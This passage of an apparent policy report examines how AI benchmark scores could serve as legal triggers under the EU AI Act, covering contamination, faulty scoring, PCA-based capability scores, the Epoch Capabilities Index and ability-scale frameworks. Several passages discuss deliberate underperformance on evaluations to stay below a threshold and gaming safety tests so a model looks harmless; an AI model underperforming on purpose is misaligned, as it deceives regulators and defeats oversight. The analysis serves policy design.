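For SWE-bench, Anthropic looked for copied answers instead. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same set of notes, a Claude model compares each fix with the original and estimates the probability that the tested model memorised it. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce do not. Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models when Anthropic left out the suspicious fixes, no matter how strict the filter was.

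This is evidence that leaks don't explain most of the recent progress, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit. A filter that looks for copied code may miss a model that writes its own code and remembers only one helpful fact, such as the parameter name that the hidden tests require. Leaks could also add several points to every model's score without changing their ranking, which would be enough to set off a trigger.

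### Faulty scoring

If a test rejects correct answers, a trigger based on it fires too late. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that failed all 82 flawed tasks would have to solve 400 of the other 418, or 96%, to score 80%. A legislator might not realize that an 80% cutoff is this strict.

Tests can also accept bad answers, which makes a trigger fire too early. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one. Maintainers don't always agree with each other's decisions, so METR also gave them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half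 of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests, and the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than on those tests.

Some of the fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. The models, unlike human contributors, had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from 2025. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do.

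OpenAI and METR found opposite errors partly because they examined different samples. OpenAI's engineers studied tasks that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are easy to find. METR's maintainers mostly studied fixes that had passed, which can reveal only overly lenient tests. METR also checked a small number of failed fixes and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix for only one of 27 problems. That sample is too small to show that OpenAI was wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that most errors across the benchmark came from overly strict tests.

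When a test contains both kinds of error, nobody can tell from the total score whether the cutoff is too high or too low. The test setup adds more noise. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, compares scores that the nonprofit measured with a plain setup against those that developers published:

| Model | Measured by CAIS | Published by the developer |
|---|---|---|
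| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |

A cutoff of 55% would cover GPT-5.4 but not Opus 4.6 under the published scores, and the reverse under CAIS's scores. Testing every model with the same setup would not fully solve this. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when CAIS ran it with OpenAI's own coding tool, so a plain setup may understate what the model can do with the tools its customers use.

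### Training for the format

A developer can raise a model's score without leaking any of the test's questions, by training it on thousands of practice tasks that look like the test. Each task has a problem report, hidden tests and a reward for passing them all. The model learns real programming this way, but it also learns habits that this kind of test rewards, such as following long and precise instructions. Real requests are often short and leave out a lot. Cognition argues that most coding tests reward models for following careful instructions, and it designed FrontierCode to check whether they can work out what the user hasn't said.

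The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the others because the failure is hard to distinguish from saturation and from differences in difficulty. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) includes results on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. On version 2.1, Cognition's model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9%. On version 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. A regulator looking only at version 2.1 would have concluded that the two models were about equal. Practice on the older format could explain why the gap appeared only on version 4, but version 2.1 could also have become too easy to separate the models.

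FrontierCode's results are also easy to misread. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and that extra training seems to have carried over to the new tasks in version 2.0. SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points ahead on version 2.0. SWE-2's fall from third place to sixth between the two versions looks suspicious because Cognition owns the test, but Kimi K3 fell just as far.

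If a law is meant to track general ability, training a model for the test's format sets off the law's trigger too early. But once legal duties depend on the score, a developer could skip that training and let the trigger go off late. This would be harder to punish than deliberately wrong answers, because no law requires a company to prepare its model for a test.

### Tests that never measured the danger

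A test that is new, secret and correctly scored can still measure the wrong thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, reviews the literature critical of benchmarks. It covers about 110 studies, according to the European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), and groups their criticisms into nine problems. One is that many tests do not measure what their makers claim, and some lack a clear definition of what they should measure. Another is that companies use scores to impress customers, which discourages them from looking hard for faults.

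In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular tests match the risks that EU rules address. They used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six tests, including MMLU, by the abilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously.

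The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because the study left out coding and mathematics tests, and general knowledge exams aren't designed to detect self-replication. But it still means that a legislator can't cover these dangers by adding other well-known exams to the list.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions private protects against leaks, but it doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were hardly less prone to saturation than public ones, although only four of their 60 tests were private, which is too few to be sure.

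Keeping a test's questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published the tasks. Cognition doesn't plan to publish its FrontierCode tasks, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own finding that its scoring makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition also sells one of the models being ranked. Relying on the company's word may be acceptable for a ranking, but a company that had to stop training because of a score would want to see the questions, and a court would probably want someone independent to see them too. The questions also become harder to keep secret as the test is used, because unless the developer hands over the model, evaluators have to send the questions to its servers and trust it not to keep them.

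Rotation replaces the questions regularly, so leaks have less time to affect scores. Officials can publish each set after retiring it so that outsiders can check the scoring, but that is too late to help a company that has already stopped a training run because of a faulty question. New sets also take a lot of work. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks of the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

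Each new set of tasks also needs a new cutoff. Suppose a law had covered models scoring at least 45% on FrontierCode 1.1, which would have included six of the eight models that Cognition compared. On version 2.0, the same cutoff would cover only Claude Opus 5.5. To keep covering the same six models, officials would have to lower it to between 19.3% and 23.9%. They could calculate this range by running the same models on both versions, as long as no developer had trained its models on the old one. But a company planning its next model could not know the new cutoff in advance, and people could dispute whether the law should cover a model that scores within the range.

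Leak detection lets officials keep using the old test after removing the questions suspected of having leaked. In the invented example, removing all the leaked questions brings the score down from 82.4% to the true 72%, provided the leaked questions were no easier than the rest. A detector that finds only three-quarters of them leaves a score of 75.7%, still below the cutoff.

False alarms are more troublesome. Suppose another model has a true ability of 82%, which is above the cutoff, and the same 40% of questions have leaked. The detector removes all of the leaked questions, but it also removes another 10% that the model solved honestly, because its solutions resemble the published ones. The score falls to 78.4%, and the model does not set off the trigger. Developers normally deny that their models have memorised a test, but a trigger would give them a reason to claim that they had. An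 outsider would need the model's full answers to check such a claim, and perhaps some of the training data, which companies rarely share.

OpenAI also recommends passwords on test files and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for when they filter their training data. Both are easy to add and still let outsiders read the test. But canary strings work only if developers filter for them, and someone who copies a question to another website may omit the string.

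*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes audit results, the tests' unstated requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner set of questions. Most of this could be published while keeping the questions secret. The invented model's two scores would be 82.4% and 72%, on opposite sides of the cutoff, so the law would have to specify which one counts.

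The Joint Research Centre wants tests to be transparent and well documented, but also to change continually so that developers can't game them. Both aims are reasonable, but meeting them together requires a body that can see the current questions and check them on everyone else's behalf. This checking takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews by engineers, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro took about 1,430. The Commission's small evaluation unit would have to arrange a similar effort for every test on its list and for each new set of questions.

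## A capability score computed from a list of benchmarks

The EU AI Act doesn't specify which benchmarks officials should use to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities (ones that match those of the most advanced models), or how to combine the scores. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a list of tests and a formula. The study, which the Joint Research Centre published as the work of outside experts, does not represent the Commission's position.

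### From several scores to one

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarise many scores. The proposal extracts the largest of these factors using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, and uses it as a measure of general capability. It works as follows:

1. The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table includes weak models as well as strong ones.
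2. For each benchmark $j$, the regulator subtracts the average score $m_j$ and divides by the standard deviation $s_j$, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.
3. PCA finds the weights $w_j$ that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible between models. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together get the largest weights.
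4. A model with scores $x_j$ then has the combined score

$$S = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

5. The regulator chooses a reference model on the border of what the law should cover. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

In an invented example, four models take three tests. The average scores are 70% for knowledge, 50% for maths and 60% for coding, and the standard deviations are 15, 20 and 10 points. The first factor from PCA gives the tests weights of 0.634, 0.579 and 0.513, and accounts for 82% of the variation. Model X is the reference. The table gives standardised scores in brackets.

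| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 85% (1.00) | 78% (1.40) | 62% (0.20) | 1.55 | Covered |
| X | 75% (0.33) | 46% (−0.20) | 74% (1.40) | 0.81 | Covered |
| Y | 75% (0.33) | 54% (0.20) | 58% (−0.20) | 0.22 | Not covered |
| Z | 45% (−1.67) | 22% (−1.40) | 46% (−1.40) | −2.59 | Not covered |

The regulator can score a new model without repeating the analysis. A model that scores 80%, 60% and 66% on the benchmarks gets a capability score of 1.02, so the law covers it.

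### Choosing the tests and the reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that each benchmark should meet five criteria:

- Researchers and companies generally accept it. Signs of this include more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons.
- It measures general ability, or adds a skill that the rest of the list lacks.
- It is not saturated. A benchmark counts as saturated when the three best models are all within one percentage point of the maximum.
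- Its questions are public, at least if companies are to test their own models.
- It is affordable. As a rough guide, a run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

The first and third criteria conflict, because a test takes time to collect citations and models improve in the meantime. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is the most cited of the four question-and-answer tests the study recommends, but the study warns that it may already be saturated. The others are MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions) and MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics). The full list also includes small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test models on longer software and machine-learning tasks.

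To save money, companies would run the cheapest tests first. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt immediately. The next step sets minimums of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass this step would take the remaining tests. These percentages are illustrative, and it is unclear from the wording whether a model is exempt if it misses either minimum or only if it misses both.

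The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its reference model, but says o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. It leaves the actual choice to the regulator because that choice depends on law and policy. PCA can rank models, but it can't determine how capable a model should be before the law applies to it. The study recommends reviewing the tests, the reference model and the instructions for running the tests every six months.

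### The trial on 33 models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models and the four question-and-answer tests. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was

$$S = 2.60\,x_{\text{MMLU-Pro}} + 3.27\,x_{\text{GPQA}} + 2.30\,x_{\text{MATH}} + 1.98\,x_{\text{HumanEval}} - 5.25$$

GPT-4o scored 0.99. Eight models scored higher, led by OpenAI's o3-mini at 3.11, and 24 scored lower.

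The weights look uneven mainly because the tests have different spreads. After standardisation, each test has between 23% and 26% of the total weight, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking. The study includes such a simplified version for officials who want something easier to explain. That version is probably better for a legal trigger, since a judge could check an average without understanding PCA.

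The researchers also checked how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. Adding random errors, typically of about five points, to the scores reversed the order of 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. Removing any one benchmark reversed between 18 and 23. They consider the ranking robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the analysis preliminary.

For a law, classifying each model correctly matters more than a stable ranking, and the trial got at least one model badly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. The researchers acknowledge the fault and present the table only as an illustration. The entry for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, also looks wrong. It has 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on MATH-level-5, the third-highest maths score in the table. The researchers filled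 a few gaps with estimates and didn't mark which ones, so the mismatch may come from an estimate or a failed test. A regulator would have to find such errors before they had legal effects.

### Saturation, gaps and changes to the list

A model that scores 100% on all four tests gets the formula's maximum score of 4.90. By January 2025, o3-mini's score was more than halfway from GPT-4o's to that maximum. The best scores are now 98% on MATH-level-5, according to Epoch AI's *o1* page, and 97% on GPQA-diamond, according to its *Claude Opus 4.5* page. The formula could therefore barely separate today's leading models. Yet neither test meets the study's definition of saturated, unless the regulator lowers the tests' maximum scores to allow for faulty questions.

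Recalculating the weights with only recent models could make this worse. Suppose the successors to the four invented models score 97%, 98%, 98% and 99% on the knowledge test. The standard deviation falls from 15 points to 0.7, so a one-point difference in raw score produces a standardised difference 21 times as large as before. Keeping old, weak models in the table prevents this, but then the saturated test contributes almost nothing to the comparison between leading models.

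A developer could keep a model outside the law by not running a test on which it would score well. Suppose Model Y's developer never runs the coding test, and the regulator substitutes the average score of 60%. Y's combined score is then 0.33, and the law doesn't apply to it. If Y could score 72% on the test, its combined score would be 0.94, which is above the threshold. To prevent this, a law would have to make every test compulsory or let officials run the missing ones.

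Changing the list can also change the result for an unchanged model. Without the coding test, X scores 0.09 and Y scores 0.38 in the invented example, so the law now covers Y. In the real table, Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. If the regulator removed HumanEval as saturated and left the other three weights unchanged, Mistral Large would move slightly ahead of GPT-4o. A plain average of the three remaining tests also puts it ahead. The six-monthly updates are necessary, but each could move a few models into or out of the law's scope.

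Models that are strong in one dangerous field and average elsewhere are a harder problem, because any average can hide a single high score. PCA can make this worse because it usually gives less weight to a test whose scores don't follow the others, even though the study asks for diverse benchmarks. In the trial, the combined score left out the second factor, which accounted for 18% of the variation.

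The first step could exempt specialised models too. A model that scored 60% on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond and 95% on the maths and coding tests would have a combined score of 2.34, far above GPT-4o's, but the first step would exempt it before the other three tests were run.

The proposal relies mainly on reputation to discourage developers from deliberately doing badly on the benchmarks. If officials get a much better result with the same method, their result counts. These measures are sensible, but publishing the benchmark weights would let a developer work out exactly how many points it needed to lose to fall below the threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 1.34, would have fallen below it by losing 11 points on GPQA-diamond alone.

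### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals better with tests that come and go. Epoch AI, which runs it, calculates a difficulty for each benchmark along with a capability for each model. Models that have taken both an old and a new test show how much harder the new one is, much as students who sit two exams let an examiner compare them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses an S-shaped curve to predict each score:

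$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c - d)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $k$ is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores can rise at different rates even on benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points on the index for WeirdML, but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

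The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This approach works even when many scores are missing, as long as there is enough overlap between tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They accept that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

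The index also gives a more plausible picture of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI puts it at 139.7, about ten points above GPT-4o. Microsoft's small Phi-4 scores 131.0, slightly above GPT-4o, although its training took less than a tenth of the compute in the EU's threshold. But the 90% interval for Phi-4 runs from 125.3 to 132.4, so Phi-4 and GPT-4o may be equally capable.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a reference model would typically fall about seven points further behind between six-monthly reviews. OpenAI's o1 was first of 86 models when it was released in December 2024, and Epoch AI now ranks it 124th of 248. If the Commission had chosen o1 as the reference in July 2025 and never updated it, about half the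 models on Epoch's list would now be above the threshold.

The index has its own problems as a trigger. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own test results have not. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.97 in Epoch AI's table of frontier models and 152 on its own page. A threshold of 150, GPT-5's score, would exempt the model under the first figure and cover it under the second. A law could freeze a version of the index for six months, but officials would still have to decide what to do when a model's interval includes the threshold.

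Saturated tests can still affect the result. Under the formula, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before it fits the model. Tim H (2026) criticises the index's dependence on this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula alone would put a score of 99.9% about 11 index points above a score of 99%. Other tests and the allowance for random error reduce the effect, but a statistical convention shouldn't decide whether a company has legal duties. Epoch also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model too strong for most of the tests might not get an index score.

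The index is no better suited to specialized models than the PCA score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The general index has almost no cybersecurity tests. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score on that index but none on the general one. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks, so a law that relied only on the general index could have missed the model it most needed to cover.

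### A second trigger for dangerous behaviour

Vanschoren, who co-wrote the proposal, addresses this problem in a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). The study argues that high capability is not the same as high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack. It therefore recommends a second trigger that uses safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour.

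Every general-purpose model would first take the capability tests and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model would then take more expensive tests, including ones on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it exceeded a capability threshold, raised concerns in the inexpensive tests or was meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis.

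This saves money but partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger. A model with average general ability but unusual skill in virology could pass the first stage without anyone testing that skill, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use. Adding a short test for each listed danger to the first stage would help close this gap at little cost.

With safety benchmarks, concern for reputation no longer discourages developers from gaming the tests, because a model that looks harmless both pleases customers and stays outside the law. Officials would need to run these tests themselves and also test versions of the model without its usual refusals.

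Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. The study recommends funding better tests and using human experts to look for dangers that fixed questions miss.

Existing general benchmarks can't fill the gap. In Bench-2-CoP, Prandi and colleagues also grouped their benchmark questions under the four main risks in the EU's code of practice, and a question could count towards more than one risk.

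| Risk | Relevant questions | Share of 194,955 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these figures overstate how much the questions test these risks. Most of the questions under manipulation are included because the researchers counted a model's tendency to make things up as part of that risk, and ordinary factual questions can reveal that tendency. Only 642 concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. Only 17 questions directly test knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 test the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

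The researchers checked their automatic sorting against expert labels for 597 questions and found good agreement. They did not study the exact list that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend. However, MMLU-Pro, which is on that list, is closely related to MMLU, one of the six tests they studied, and adding mathematics and short programming problems would do little to cover these risks.

The other ability the AI Act asks officials to consider is adaptability to new tasks. In the same count, only 169 of the 194,955 questions had anything to do with learning new tasks, and 135 of those came from a single exam.

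## Scoring generality across domains and levels of difficulty

A combined benchmark score can rank models by capability, but officials applying the EU AI Act must first decide which models are general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends mainly on training compute and the ability to produce language. In 2025, two groups of researchers proposed measuring generality more directly. Both list mental abilities, test a model on each, and combine the results into a single number or verdict.

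Both lists draw on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on more than a century of statistical studies of ability tests. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, so researchers who adapt it for AI can start from an existing list, though they must choose which parts to keep.

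### Four domains for the EU

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, set out to make the Act's phrase "significant generality" measurable. The Joint Research Centre published their framework, like the capability score, as the work of outside experts. They started from 14 abilities that earlier researchers had compiled for comparing people with AI, and kept four:

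- Attention and search: finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
- Comprehension and compositional expression: understanding ideas and expressing them, in words or in another form.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples, and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers, rules and probabilities to reach new conclusions.

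The ten they left out include memory, planning, vision, social understanding and physical movement. They did this to spare developers work, and accept that another selection could be just as defensible. Leaving out movement makes sense, since a chatbot can do a lot without a body. Leaving out planning is harder to justify in a law that also covers models that carry out long jobs on their own.

### How ADeLe measures an ability

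To test the four domains, Burden and colleagues recommend Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method that all four of them helped to develop. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe the full version, which has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a question hard, such as its length. It works like this:

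1. Researchers write a rubric for each scale. It describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example questions for each level.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the rubrics to rate every question on every scale. One logic puzzle might need level 4 in logical reasoning and level 0 in understanding other people's minds.
3. The model under test answers all the questions. There are 16,108, taken from 20 existing benchmarks.
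4. For each ability, evaluators sort the questions by level. They set aside any question that demands more of some other ability, because a model might fail it for the wrong reason.
5. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time is its ability.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. But ADeLe takes its difficulty figures from the rubrics rather than from many models' scores, so a model's ability score doesn't change when evaluators test other models.

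Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions suitable for measuring knowledge of natural science, which corresponded to an ability of 4.3. If evaluators repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level of difficulty would not change. A legal cutoff expressed as an ability rather than a percentage could therefore still work if the mix of easy and hard questions changed.

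It is less clear what the levels mean in human terms. Zhou and colleagues intended each level to be about ten times harder than the last, so that roughly one person in 1,000 could answer a typical level-4 question. Burden and colleagues put the figure at one in 10,000. Neither figure comes from testing people on the questions. Zhou and colleagues give the Sally–Anne test as an example of what might be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children can pass it by about the age of five. In this test, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where someone else has moved it.

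Burden and colleagues want to fix this by giving a few hundred questions per domain to human volunteers. That would work for the lower levels. At the top of the scale, evaluators would need around 100,000 people to find one who could answer, so they would have to extrapolate. They would also have to choose whom to test, because graduates would produce a different scale from the general public.

A language model can be a reasonable rater. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters, scoring 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, scored 0.83. A regulator could therefore use one fixed, downloadable version as the official rater and let outsiders repeat the ratings. It should not choose a very small model, since one with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.74.

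### What the ratings explain and predict

Zhou and colleagues first used the ratings to check whether each benchmark contained a good spread of difficulty in the abilities it was meant to test and made low demands on all others. None of the 20 met both conditions. MedCalcBench, supposedly a test of medical calculation, mostly tested whether a model could pick out the relevant information. A task list in a law could easily have the same flaw if the drafters relied on the names of the tests.

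The ratings also help to explain scores that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model solved 90.5% of GSM8K problems but only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard problems, though both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. GSM8K problems typically require levels 0 to 2 and OlymMATH Hard problems around 4 or 5, so both scores are about what one would expect.

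For each of 15 AI models, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's ratings alone. They scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a question the AI model got right receives a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the estimated probability |
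|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. So the ratings capture something that carries over to unfamiliar questions. But the new benchmarks came from the same collection, which contains only text questions with clear answers, so these results are not evidence that ADeLe can predict whether a model will finish a week-long software project. An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough to suggest which models need a closer look, but too low to decide a company's legal duties without running the test itself.

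### From four abilities to one verdict

Once a model has four ability scores, somebody has to turn them into a yes or no. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average, all of which come from one formula:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ability in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. The lower $p$ is, the more a single weak ability pulls the result down. Another option is to set a pass mark in each domain and require a minimum number of passes, such as three out of four.

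The researchers leave the choice of rule and cutoff to the authorities. They lean towards the ordinary average because it is the simplest and the three averages usually differed by less than 0.1 on the 15 language models they tried. Those models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the newest from around the end of 2024. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Average ability | Cutoff 3.5 | Cutoff 4.0 | Cutoff 4.5 |
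|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 3.68 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 4.13 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| o1 | 5.33 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
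| All 15 models | | 8 caught | 4 caught | 1 caught |

Burden and colleagues think a cutoff of about 4.0 fits what people intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include. But by their own figures, it would narrowly exclude GPT-4o and include a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters.

A cutoff of 4.0 also looks much too strict for the current law. Llama 3.2 1B just reaches the one billion parameters mentioned in the Act's recital 98. To include it, the cutoff would have to be about 1.6, which would bring in 13 of the 15 models. A cutoff of 4.0 would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which is so large that it would pass the Commission's compute figure of 10^23 FLOP after about 41 billion tokens of training, a tiny amount for a modern model. The framework might work better for settling disputes about unusual models than for replacing the compute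 figure.

Developers constantly modify existing models, and regulators need to know when the result counts as a new model with duties of its own. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, the same four researchers (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) also propose using ability profiles for this, by comparing them before and after the change. They again leave the threshold to officials, and write that no objective answer exists.

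### Ten domains for human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as a person across the board. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, make this more exact by comparing a system with a well-educated adult in ten domains. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models in October 2025:

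| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

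OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so these totals are a record of 2025 and not a guide to today's best systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, but no fixed set of questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and judge the results by hand. This protects the definition from saturation and contamination, since it doesn't depend on any one test remaining useful. But two careful evaluators can arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. If legal duties began at 60%, a company would be unlikely to accept a score of 61% on that basis.

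The definition also gives little weight to learning. Storing new information in long-term memory counts for 10%, and adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, counts for 1%. GPT-5 scored zero on both. A model could reach 89% without either ability, although a novelty test is supposed to measure both.

A model's score also depends on the test setup. Developers can partly make up for missing memory by giving a model a very long prompt, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Burden and colleagues would let policymakers decide which tools a model may use in the test. That seems the better approach for a law, because if a model with a search tool can help someone build a weapon, it matters little that the model would recall the facts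 poorly without one.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their total score as a measure of danger. They list systems that could start a pandemic or attack power grids as separate categories, which could arrive before or after AGI. A law meant to prevent catastrophes could therefore take effect too late if it applied only to systems with a high AGI score.

### What an average can hide

Suppose Model P has abilities of 5.4 in attention, 5.2 in comprehension, 5.2 in reasoning and 0.2 in learning. Model Q has 3.9 in all four. Both are invented. With a cutoff of 4.0, the possible rules give these results:

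| Rule | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.0, caught | 3.9, missed |
| Geometric mean | 2.3, missed | 3.9, missed |
| Harmonic mean | 0.7, missed | 3.9, missed |
| At least three of four domains | 3 passes, caught | 0 passes, missed |
| All four domains | 3 passes, missed | 0 passes, missed |

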